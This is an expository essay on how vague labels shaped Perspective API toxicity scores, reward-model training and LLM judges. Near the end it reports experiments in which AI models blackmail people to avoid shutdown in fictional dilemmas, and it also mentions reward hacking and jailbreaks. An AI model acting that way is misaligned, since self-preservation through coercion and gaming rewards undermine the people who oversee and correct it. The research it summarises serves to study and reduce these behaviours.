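A developer can publish a definition and still train a classifier on labels that don't follow it. This happened with Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, the Google unit that helped build the Wikipedia attack classifier. Perspective gives a piece of text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Publishers used the scores to help moderate comments. Researchers also used them to decide which texts to call toxic, so in many studies "toxic" came to mean a Perspective score above 0.5.

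### From Wikipedia comments to a public service

*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the project to a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. Jigsaw also cited a survey in which 27 percent of American internet users had chosen not to post something after seeing someone harassed. This background helps explain why Jigsaw's definition of toxicity mentions people leaving a discussion.

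Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017 and collected its training labels much as Wulczyn and colleagues had collected theirs. At least ten Crowdflower workers labelled each comment, and some of the comments came from Wikipedia's talk pages. But Jigsaw's workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic" instead of looking for personal attacks. They also marked features such as profanity, insults and threats, for which Jigsaw built separate scores.

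A second group of models learned from 16 million comments that moderators at The New York Times had reviewed. The moderators had tagged the comments long before anyone planned to train a classifier on them. A former editor told Rieder and Skop that most rejected comments had the single tag "inflammatory", and that the newspaper would probably have used finer tags if it had known about this use. Other news sites later used the score that estimated how likely the Times was to reject a comment, so one newsroom's habits affected moderation elsewhere.

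Perspective processed 500 million requests a day at its peak, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a critical review of how researchers used the API.

### "And" in the definition, "or" in the instructions

Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that will probably make people leave a discussion. Under this definition, a comment must meet both conditions to be toxic. The workers' instructions, which Rieder and Skop quote, instead described a comment that was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, "or otherwise somewhat likely" to make someone leave. As Hartmann and colleagues point out, this allowed workers to label a comment toxic if it met either condition.

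Two invented comments show the difference:

| Comment | Rude, disrespectful or unreasonable? | Likely to make someone leave? | Label under "and" | Label under "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You lucky idiot, you won again!" (to a friend) | Yes | No | Not toxic | Toxic |
| "Most of us here are doctors, so you might be happier in another forum." | No | Yes | Not toxic | Toxic |

Some readers would call the second comment disrespectful too, since neither wording explains how far that word goes.

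The number of comments counted as toxic can change greatly depending on whether a comment must be both rude and likely to make someone leave, or only one of these. If 10 percent of comments are rude, 8 percent are likely to make someone leave and 6 percent are both, then 6 percent are toxic if both conditions are required and 12 percent (10 + 8 − 6) are toxic if either is enough. Jigsaw's workers gave one toxicity rating covering both conditions, so their ratings don't show how many comments met only one.

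The word "otherwise" allows another reading, in which rudeness is one way of making people leave. Workers who read the instructions that way would have assumed that rude comments drive people away, and would probably still have labelled both examples toxic.

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) use a third wording in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, a paper from Jigsaw. They count a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment as toxic if it "would make someone want to leave a conversation". This is easier to satisfy than the public definition, because a comment that puts off one sensitive reader may not put off people in general. They also call the task "inherently complex and subjective".

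So Perspective had a definition, but a single sentence left the concept underspecified. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found many of the gaps when they gave 49 annotators a slightly adapted version of Jigsaw's instructions. The annotators, who had about an hour of training, judged text written by language models. They found it unclear whether to count text that:

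- reports neutrally on war or crime
- quotes a toxic remark, even to disagree with it
- is sarcastic or satirical
- expresses a discriminatory political opinion
- is rude about a hateful group, such as Nazis
- contains a slur that only members of the group may use
- discusses sex, as in an article on sexual health
- makes only partial sense
- lacks the context needed to judge it

The instructions told annotators to answer "I'm not sure" when in doubt, but they did so for only about 1 percent of their labels, so they must have settled most of the unclear cases by their own judgement. Their agreement (an alpha of 0.48) was close to the 0.45 for the Wikipedia attack labels, which had no definition. The two groups judged different texts, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the definition helped.

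Hartmann and colleagues also question whether toxicity makes people leave. They cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent on social media, and a study in which toxic conversations on Twitter attracted more replies. But a toxic conversation can attract more replies and still drive away the person under attack, whom Jigsaw had set out to protect. The evidence does suggest that a comment's effect depends on the reader, so nobody can determine it from the text alone, which is all Perspective receives.

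### What a score of 0.7 means

Perspective's score estimates how likely a reader is to find a comment toxic. It doesn't measure severity, so a comment scored 0.9 isn't necessarily worse than one scored 0.6.

Hartmann and colleagues add that Jigsaw normalized the scores on a collection in which half of the comments were toxic. In most forums, far fewer are. Suppose a score s is an accurate probability for that collection, and a share b of a forum's comments is toxic. If toxic comments in the forum resemble those in the collection, and harmless ones do too, the probability p that a comment in the forum is toxic follows from

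p / (1 − p) = s / (1 − s) × b / (1 − b)

If 1 percent of a forum's comments are toxic, a comment with a score of 0.7 has a 2.3 percent chance of being toxic. A comment needs a score of 0.99 to have an even chance of being toxic. But researchers used thresholds such as 0.5 and 0.7 for very different collections of text, often without reporting which threshold they had chosen.

### What researchers used it for

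Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective:

| Use | Papers |
|---|---|
| Baseline to compare with other classifiers | 83 |
| Measuring toxicity in online discussions | 50 |
| Filtering the training data of language models | 29 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Criticism of Perspective itself | 18 |

One researcher sorted the papers. A language model given the same excerpts chose the same category about 80 percent of the time, so the exact split depends partly on judgement.

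The 83 baseline papers tested Perspective, but Hartmann and colleagues argue that these tests didn't establish whether it measured toxicity. Some compared its scores with labels for another concept, such as hate speech. When the labels were for toxicity, they usually came from the same annotation scheme as Perspective's own training data. Another 140 papers used Perspective as their measuring instrument, so its errors affected their results.

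Some of these researchers set out to study hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models, but measured toxicity without mentioning the difference. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that compared Perspective's scores with human labels for incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. F1 was no higher than 0.33 at any threshold. A classifier would score 0.33 if, for example, a third of the tweets it flagged were uncivil and it flagged a third of the uncivil tweets.

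The low F1 shows that a toxicity score is a poor substitute for a measure of incivility. It doesn't show that Perspective was bad at detecting toxicity, because some comments, such as accusing an opponent of lying, may be uncivil without being toxic. A fuller definition that distinguished toxicity from related concepts would have made the mismatch easier to notice, though researchers could still have ignored it.

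### The same text with a new score

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time and didn't announce every update. To see how this affected research, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to test whether language models will continue them with toxic text (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). Perspective's scores in 2020 had determined which prompts were themselves labeled toxic.

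By February 2023, the number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. Pozzobon and colleagues call this a 49 percent fall, though their counts give 46 percent. About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way, although the text was identical.

The updates also affected HELM, a benchmark that compares language models on many tests. HELM's makers scored each model's output when they added the model, so its toxicity ranking mixed scores from different versions of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of all 37 models when the benchmark was less than six months old. The share of toxic output changed for 13 models, and the rank changed for 24. For OpenAI's text-curie-001, the share dropped from 10.7 to 9.0 percent, which moved it from 35th place to 23rd. The models with the least toxic output stayed near the top, so the mixed scores mainly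 affected lower ranks.

Comparing scores from different versions of Perspective can also make a new method look better than it is. For one technique that makes language models less toxic, the average of the worst score per prompt was 33.2 percent when published and 23.6 percent when rescored a few months later. An equally good method tested with the newer version would have looked much better when compared with the published score.

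Retraining a toxicity classifier is reasonable, since slurs and coded language change. But users couldn't keep an older version, and Jigsaw's one-sentence definition was too vague for an outsider to tell whether the new scores came from correcting thousands of mistakes or from adopting a more lenient standard.

### Filtering and grading with the same tool

Developers of language models used Perspective at several stages, which created a loop:

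1. Researchers used it to label prompts as toxic or non-toxic.
2. Developers used it to score text from the web, removed text with high scores and trained a model on the rest.
3. They tested the model by having it continue the prompts, then scored the continuations with Perspective.

Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering at Jigsaw, described both the filtering and the testing in a 2023 interview for Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*. She said this kind of test had become the standard for toxicity in language models, and that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all used it. She also warned that developers who remove too much text can leave a model unable to talk about some identities.

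The table shows what happens to correct and incorrect scores in this loop:

| Text | Perspective's score | During filtering | If the trained model writes similar text |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open insult | High | Developers remove it | Counts against the model |
| A harmless remark that mentions gay people | High, wrongly | Developers remove it | Counts against the model |
| A politely worded prejudice | Low, wrongly | Developers keep it | Doesn't count against the model |
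| An ordinary remark | Low | Developers keep it | Doesn't count against the model |

The two errors in the middle rows don't worsen the test result. A model that has learned to avoid mentioning gay people gets a better score, and one that has learned to express prejudice politely isn't penalized. Only a test that doesn't rely on Perspective can reveal these problems.

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind ran such a test by training a language model on C4, a large collection of web pages, and then training others on C4 without the pages that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. They filtered with Perspective because it was the closest match to the automatic test they would use later. Only 22 percent of the pages remained at the strictest threshold.

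Filtering worked very well by the automatic measure. The researchers had each model continue each non-toxic prompt 25 times and measured the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scored above 0.5. That share was 44 percent for the original model and 17 percent for the most strictly filtered one. Adding a second filter, on the model's output, reduced it to 1 percent. To avoid using Perspective for that filter, the researchers trained a separate classifier on Civil Comments. But Jigsaw had released that dataset with toxicity labels, so the classifier's standard for toxicity probably overlapped with Perspective's.

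People also judged the filtered models' output to be less toxic on average, so the improvement didn't come entirely from using Perspective both to filter and to measure toxicity. But human ratings differed sharply from Perspective's on continuations that it scored above 0.75. After the strongest detoxification measures, annotators considered most of those continuations harmless. A description of a beer with "a hint of spiciness" scored 0.90.

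False alarms make up a larger share of high scores when there is less toxic text. Suppose Perspective flags 80 toxic continuations and 20 harmless ones, so 80 percent of its flags are correct. If filtering reduces these to 4 toxic and 15 harmless continuations, only 21 percent of the flags are correct, and further reductions in the number of flags will mostly remove harmless text.

For example, the word "gay" appeared in 4.1 percent of the original model's continuations that scored above 0.5, but in 30.2 percent of those from the most strictly filtered model. One of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged 34 percent toxic, 32 percent false alarms and the rest unclear.

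Dialect affected the automatic test too. After strict filtering, prompts in African American English led to at least one high-scoring continuation 22 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for prompts in English associated with white speakers. Human annotators found similar levels of toxicity for both dialects, though they rated only 100 samples for each.

Filtering also made the model worse at predicting text, especially text about some ethnic minorities and text in African American English. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Albert Xu and colleagues, 2021) had similarly found that making language models less toxic can amplify social biases. A toxicity test can't detect the drop in prediction because it scores only what a model writes, not how well the model handles other people's language.

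Results from the strictest filter overstate the downsides of ordinary filtering. Only 0.6 percent of C4 pages scored 0.5 or more, so a developer who removed only those would have kept nearly all the pages. Welbl and colleagues note that thresholds for moderating comments should be much higher, between 0.7 and 0.9.

### The case for Perspective

Hartmann and colleagues accept that researchers had good reasons to choose Perspective. It was free and fast, and it came with advice on choosing thresholds. They also cite a test on hate speech data meant to represent one day on Twitter, in which Perspective outperformed academic hate speech models but still performed very poorly. Researchers may not have had a better tool, but that didn't make Perspective accurate enough to support their conclusions.

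Jigsaw was unusually open for a company. It published its finding that Perspective gave high scores to harmless sentences containing words such as "gay", then ran a public competition to reduce the problem. According to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, Jigsaw released individual labels from almost 9,000 annotators, which other researchers could use to study disagreement. Its list of publications includes a survey of how annotators' experiences can affect their labels. However, Rieder and Skop describe the comments used to train the main toxicity score as proprietary, and Hartmann and colleagues found no documentation of who had labelled them.

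The critics concede that this openness made Perspective's faults easier to find. They caution that the amount of criticism doesn't show it was worse than tools outsiders can't inspect.

Jigsaw also intended a more modest use for the scores than many researchers did. It discouraged fully automatic moderation and meant the scores mainly to help moderators decide what to review. A moderator with a written policy can use a vague score to find the most likely problems first, then apply the policy to each comment. A researcher who reports that 5 percent of a model's output is toxic doesn't apply a policy after scoring, so the reported figure is vague too.

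### Which faults a definition could have prevented

| Fault | Main cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Labels don't match the public definition | Jigsaw worded the definition and the instructions differently | Use one definition for both |
| Annotators are unsure about quotations, sarcasm and reclaimed slurs | The definition is too short | Write rules for these cases |
| Researchers measure incivility with a toxicity score | The concept's limits are vague, and researchers don't check the match | State what the concept excludes, and validate each new use |
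| The same text gets a different score later | Jigsaw retrained the model without notice | Number the versions and keep old ones available |
| Nobody outside can explain why the scores are biased against a dialect | Jigsaw didn't document the annotators or all of the data | Publish the guidelines, data and information about annotators |
| An abusive Hindi word scores 0.10, but the same insult in English scores 0.97 | The model works less well in some languages | Test each language separately |
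| Filtering errors don't show up in the final test | Developers use one tool for both | Have people judge some of the output |

A better definition would therefore have directly addressed only the first two faults and part of the third. Even a precisely defined classifier would have caused problems if Jigsaw had changed it secretly, or if developers had used it both to filter a model's training data and to grade that model.

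But a definition would have made several of the other faults easier to investigate. Outsiders could have labelled a sample of the 10,000 prompts that stopped being toxic and checked whether the old or the new scores matched the definition better. They could have done the same with tweets in African American English. With only Jigsaw's sentence to go on, they would have had to decide how to label reclaimed slurs, and Jigsaw could reasonably have disagreed.

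### The shutdown

Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI, lower demand for a separate toxicity tool, and Jigsaw's shift to new problems. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another service.

After the shutdown, nobody will be able to rescore old text to check a published result. To preserve some of the evidence, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets and asked Jigsaw to publish the model versions and annotation guidelines. Researchers can use the scores to compare new classifiers with Perspective, but agreement with Perspective won't show that a new classifier identifies toxicity correctly.

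Jigsaw's idea of toxicity will also outlast the service, because Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for its competitions. Models that apply a written policy don't inherit that idea, but whoever writes the policy has to decide what "toxic" means. OpenAI's free moderation service has a fixed list of categories, and OpenAI may change the underlying model without changing the name that users call, so researchers who adopt the service could face the same problem with changing scores.

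## Undefined labels in preference training and AI judges

Developers used Perspective to filter a chatbot's training text and to grade its output. A reward model is a scoring model with a more direct effect, because developers train the chatbot to get high scores from it. The reward model itself is trained on people's choices between two answers. These annotators usually have to pick the "better" answer, or the more helpful or harmful one, so their own ideas of those words determine what the chatbot learns to do.

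### From choices to scores

The method is the one that Christiano and colleagues used to teach a simulated robot a backflip, with written answers in place of video clips. If the reward model gives each answer a score r, their formula for predicting people's choices can be rewritten as a logistic function:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Developers then use reinforcement learning to adjust the chatbot until its answers score highly.

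A reward model predicts which of two answers annotators will prefer, and only the difference between the answers' scores affects that prediction. Adding 10 points to every score would leave the predictions unchanged, so no particular score marks where harm begins. If annotators compare two terrible answers, the model learns which one they considered less bad, but not that both are unacceptable.

### Crowdworkers' own ideas of "helpful" and "harmful"

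*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described an early project of this kind at the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with language models and saw two replies at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they chose the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as help planning a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply.

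The researchers mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit", because they wanted to evaluate training techniques, not to define the words. They also believed that human feedback is most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalize, much as Manning had argued about textual inference. And they hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would make their dataset about as useful, for the effort involved, as a smaller, more carefully checked one.

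The first reason is a good one for an experiment on training methods, but it doesn't support a claim that the resulting chatbot is harmless, because that claim depends on what "harmless" means.

Early on, about 20 crowdworkers produced roughly 80 percent of the data. The researchers decided whom to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, assuming that people who write well also judge well. Only the worker having the conversation made each choice, so no other workers' judgments could offset that worker's errors.

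The researchers' choices matched the crowdworkers' on about 63 percent of roughly 320 pairs of replies, which is a kappa of 0.26 if chance agreement is 50 percent. Some of the disagreement may come from pairs in which both replies were about equally good. The figure doesn't show how much came from different ideas of helpfulness.

The reward models still learned a lot from these labels. On a separate set of comparisons written to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, they chose the better answer 86 percent of the time, compared with an average of 75 percent that another team had reported for people. But in their three worst errors, they preferred a more impressive but misleading reply to one that admitted ignorance. In one case, the better reply to a question about US presidential elections admitted not knowing the answer, but the reward model strongly favoured a reply that claimed to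 have looked it up and contained subtle mistakes.

Bai and colleagues told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and workers often chose replies with broken web links. The labels therefore partly rewarded replies for seeming helpful. Another possible explanation for the election error, the researchers say, is that people wrote both replies, while the reward model had trained only on text by language models.

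Reinforcement learning can make such errors worse, because it searches for whatever scores highly. To test for this, the researchers trained one reward model on each half of the data, then trained a chatbot using the first and scored its answers with both. After about 150,000 training samples, the first model began scoring the answers higher than the second did, a sign that the chatbot was exploiting quirks of the first. This check can't reveal a misunderstanding that affects both halves of the data, such as workers' trust in links they hadn't opened.

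### Several criteria in one score

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when choices depend on something the reward model never sees, which they call hidden context. It can be the annotator's identity or the question the annotator was answering. They note that annotators who interpret the instructions differently may in effect be labelling for different objectives.

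They proved that a reward model trained on such choices ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by how often people prefer it to each alternative.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to fast for a week, and annotators rank three answers from least to most harmful. Answer A is a refusal, B gives instructions with medical warnings, and C gives instructions without them. Sixty percent of annotators think any such advice is harmful but warnings help, so they rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40 percent think leaving the person without information is worst, so they rank them B, C, A.

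| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: refuses | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| B: explains with warnings | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| C: explains without warnings | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

A wins 60 percent of the choices against B and against C, but the reward model ranks B first because B wins every choice against C. No three scores can reproduce all of these percentages under the logistic formula, and fitting it gives about 0.3 for B, 0 for A and −1.2 for C. The model therefore predicts that 58 percent of people will prefer B to A, when 60 percent prefer A.

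B may well be the best answer, since no annotator ranks it last. But nobody chose to settle the disagreement that way, and the outcome also depends on which answers the developer happened to include. If annotators had compared only A and B, A would have won.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of research on voting and machine learning, lists among Borda count's known faults that it can fail to choose an option that beats every rival head-to-head. It also cites the objection that the comparison with voting is flawed because elections have a fixed list of candidates, while a chatbot can write countless answers and changes during training. The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and the reward model can give any answer any score. Real reward models probably follow Borda count only roughly.

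Comparisons also don't show how much a choice matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This saves most users a little reading but could deprive poorer students of the information they need to afford college. Bai and colleagues did ask workers how strongly they preferred a reply, but used the answers only to discard the weakest preferences.

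Siththaranjan and colleagues then used Bai and colleagues' HH-RLHF dataset to test the effect of mixing two criteria. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness choices, one on the harmlessness choices and one on both. They tested the models on ordinary requests and on jailbreaks, which are requests designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer.

| Training data | Scored the harmful answer to a jailbreak higher | Identified the more helpful answer to an ordinary request |
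|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model had no information about which question each choice answered, so helpfulness sometimes outweighed harm. To address this, the researchers used a model that estimates a range of scores for each answer. Ranking answers by the low end of the range reduced the figure from 25.1 percent to 13.4 percent in the better of two versions, with 66.2 percent accuracy on helpfulness.

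A developer can also use the ranges as a warning that the labels mix criteria. In one version, the answers accounted for 89 percent of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77 percent on the harmlessness data, but only 53 percent on the combined data. But a developer can't tell from these figures which criteria are mixed, and the two questions in this experiment differed from each other far more than most annotators' ideas of "harmful" do.

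### Working out the criteria afterwards

Some researchers try to recover the criteria from the choices. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) gave a language model pairs of answers and people's choices between them, and asked for rules that would explain the choices, such as "select the more polite output". They merged similar rules and had a model apply each one to the data. The rules that best reproduced the choices formed a short "constitution".

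They applied this to comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics. In both, a rule to choose the "overly lengthy" answer matched 57 to 58 percent of the choices it applied to. A rule to choose numbered lists matched 62 percent in Chatbot Arena and 72 percent in PRISM. A rule to put neutrality ahead of information matched 58 percent in PRISM but only 41 percent in Chatbot Arena, where people more often chose the other answer.

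Few developers would put "prefer overly long answers" in a definition of helpfulness. But the preference for length is weak, since chance would produce a match of 50 percent, and some of the longer answers may have been better.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, analysed seven datasets, including HH-RLHF, LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and Community Alignment, which covers people's values. They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks down the difference between two answers into a few features from a learned list, and didn't ask a language model to guess the rules. A language model then described the features in words, and the researchers estimated how each one affected an answer's chance of being chosen, holding length constant.

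| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |

In HH-RLHF, people generally penalized compliance with violent or illegal requests, but in LMArena they generally penalized refusals, often of toxic requests. Developers commonly mix such datasets, so they may be training a model on contradictory ideas of what makes a good answer.

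Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the corrected data scored 46.2 percent on a safety test, compared with 8.9 percent before the correction and 25 percent for random guessing. Its other abilities didn't measurably suffer. The team had to decide that the refusals were right, so it still needed a view of what a good answer is.

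The recovered features can also be misleading. The result for sustainability looks like hostility to environmental concerns, even though three quarters of the dataset's annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. After reading the examples, the researchers concluded that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the requests. A reward model could still learn to penalize sustainability where it is relevant.

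The argument for defining concepts first left open the possibility that an outsider could work out what annotators meant from their labels. These methods partly achieve this. The features provided about two thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. When annotators had explained their choices, 60 percent of the explanations matched at least one of the features the program found in that pair, compared with 33 percent for features picked at random.

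Neither method shows that annotators used the criteria it finds, and Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several constitutions may fit the same choices equally well. The methods also can't find a criterion unless the answers differ on it. PRISM and Community Alignment both instructed annotators to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers differed mainly in style and in whether they engaged with the question, while Community Alignment's differed in the values they expressed. This is probably because PRISM used answers from 21 language models, while Community Alignment asked a single model for answers with diverse values.

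### Written principles

*Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, replaced the crowdworkers' harmlessness choices with those of a language model that followed written principles. People still supplied the helpfulness choices. A written principle can be as vague as a label. Findeis and colleagues cite research in which models learned from the principle "do what's best for humanity", which leaves almost everything to the model's interpretation.

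In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its chatbot Claude. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, describes it as teaching Claude how to think and not just what to do. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) say in *Scaling Laws* that it is 20,000 words long and that Anthropic uses it to train Claude, both on examples and through reinforcement learning.

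Examples alone are ambiguous, which is one reason to explain a standard at such length. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They wrote two documents explaining the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The first explained them by a liking for affordable things, the second by a liking for American things. They trained one copy of a small language model on texts discussing the first document and another copy on texts discussing the second, then trained both on identical conversations about cheese. The first copy then preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second favoured more pro-American political opinions. Because the examples were the same, the written explanations must have caused the difference.

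Besides the toy case of cheese, the researchers tested rules for behaving safely. They compared five bare rules with two expanded versions of similar length, one that added explanations and one that added detailed subrules. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour in situations unlike the training examples. One model trained on the bare rules misinterpreted its safety policies to justify harmful acts in 20 percent of cases. That fell to 12 percent with subrules and 2 percent with explanations.

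Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found a similar benefit from giving reasons. They used fictional dilemmas in which an AI can reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing someone to avoid being shut down. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, took the unethical option 22 percent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar cases in which an AI behaved well reduced the rate only to 15 percent. When the AI in the training cases also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

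More reasoned data reduced the rate to about 1 percent. Conversations in which Claude advised a user facing an ethical dilemma reduced it to the same level with about one twenty-eighth as much text, although they looked much less like the test. In the last step of making those conversations, Claude rewrote its advice to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the rate was 19 percent.

Claude, rather than crowdworkers, generated all of these cases, and in the first experiments a language model removed those in which the AI misbehaved. The study therefore compares examples with and without reasons, not undefined labels with defined ones. The effect of the rewriting step still suggests that a written standard can improve training data, though a second draft may have improved the advice in other ways.

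Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting cases with the reward model Anthropic used at the time, but this worked even worse than the simple filter. They think the reward model was a poor judge of appropriate behaviour in such situations. Most of the safety training data at that time came from ordinary chats, so a score that works for chat may not work for an AI system acting by itself.

### Language models as judges

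Developers increasingly use a language model, known as a judge, to rate text in place of annotators. Agarwal and colleagues count judges among the measurement instruments that need a definition first. A judge that classifies text as "harmful" or not without a definition applies an unstated one, just as a crowdworker does. That unstated definition comes from its training, which may include preference data from people who had no definition either.

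A prompt in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) tells an AI judge that it is an expert rater of harmful responses and should use its "overall judgement". The prompt suggests three questions to consider, which cover offence or discrimination, help with dangerous or illegal acts, and consequential advice given "without modesty or care". The judge then answers yes or no. This is about as much guidance as a crowdworker gets from a one-sentence definition. The prompt doesn't explain, for example, whether a crime novel with a realistic burglary helps with an illegal act.

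Like the classifiers that read a policy, a judge given a fuller definition may not follow it. Findeis and colleagues tested this by reversing people's choices in a dataset and deriving rules from the reversed choices. With those rules, GPT-4o matched 66 percent of the reversed choices, up from 27 percent without them. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same rules. Newer models follow instructions better, but giving a judge a definition that contradicts its usual choices is still a good way to test whether it uses the definition.

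*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that AI judges often gave the same text different scores when they rated it again, and that in the worst case the ratings were almost arbitrary. Averaging several runs would make the scores steadier, but it wouldn't correct a mistaken idea of harm. Using several models wouldn't correct it either if they share the mistake, as Wang and Song's four models did on HateCheck.

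### Testing judges against people

Developers usually check a judge by comparing its ratings with people's. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) asked instead whether a language model could take one person's place in a group of annotators without noticeably changing how well the group agrees. They replaced each annotator in turn with the model and recalculated agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) on many random samples of the items. The model passed on film ratings (p = 0.004) but not on political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact (p = 0.155). In this test, a low p-value is evidence that the model and a person are interchangeable, so the PolitiFact result leaves the question open.

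A model that passes agrees with the group about as well as a person does, which may not be very well. In a group like Dina, Eli and Fay, who each object to something different, a model could pass with a fourth idea of toxicity. If annotators hardly agree at all, random labels might pass.

Comparing a judge with people is harder still when a text has more than one correct rating. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, examine items for which one person may find several ratings reasonable, because the criteria allow more than one interpretation. Most rating forms make the person pick one anyway. Suppose 100 people consider two comments:

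| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| First comment | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| Second comment | 20 | 40 | 40 |

If a quarter of the 40 people who find both ratings reasonable for the second comment choose "toxic", it gets 20 + 10 = 30 "toxic" votes, the same as the first. But 60 people think "toxic" would be a reasonable rating for the second comment, compared with only 30 for the first. A platform that wants to hide comments that most people think could reasonably be called toxic should hide only the second, but it can't distinguish the two by their vote counts.

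Forced choices can also make a good AI judge look bad. Suppose the annotators and the judge all think a comment that quotes a slur could reasonably be rated either "toxic" or "not toxic". If the annotators tend to choose "not toxic" when in doubt and the judge tends to choose "toxic", their ratings count as a disagreement even though they understand the comment in the same way. A judge with a different idea of toxicity could match the annotators' ratings better.

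An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, tests five commercial language models as judges of toxicity on the Civil Comments dataset. The judge selected by the usual checks performed 34 percent worse than the one selected by a method that allows for several reasonable ratings. The method assumes that everyone who finds the same ratings reasonable for an item is equally likely to choose each one, though some people may be more cautious than others.

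A definition could settle some of these cases in advance, for instance by specifying how to treat a quoted slur. For the rest, Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting raters select every answer they find reasonable. When there are only two answers, a "maybe" option gives the same information, provided raters are told to use it whenever both answers seem reasonable.
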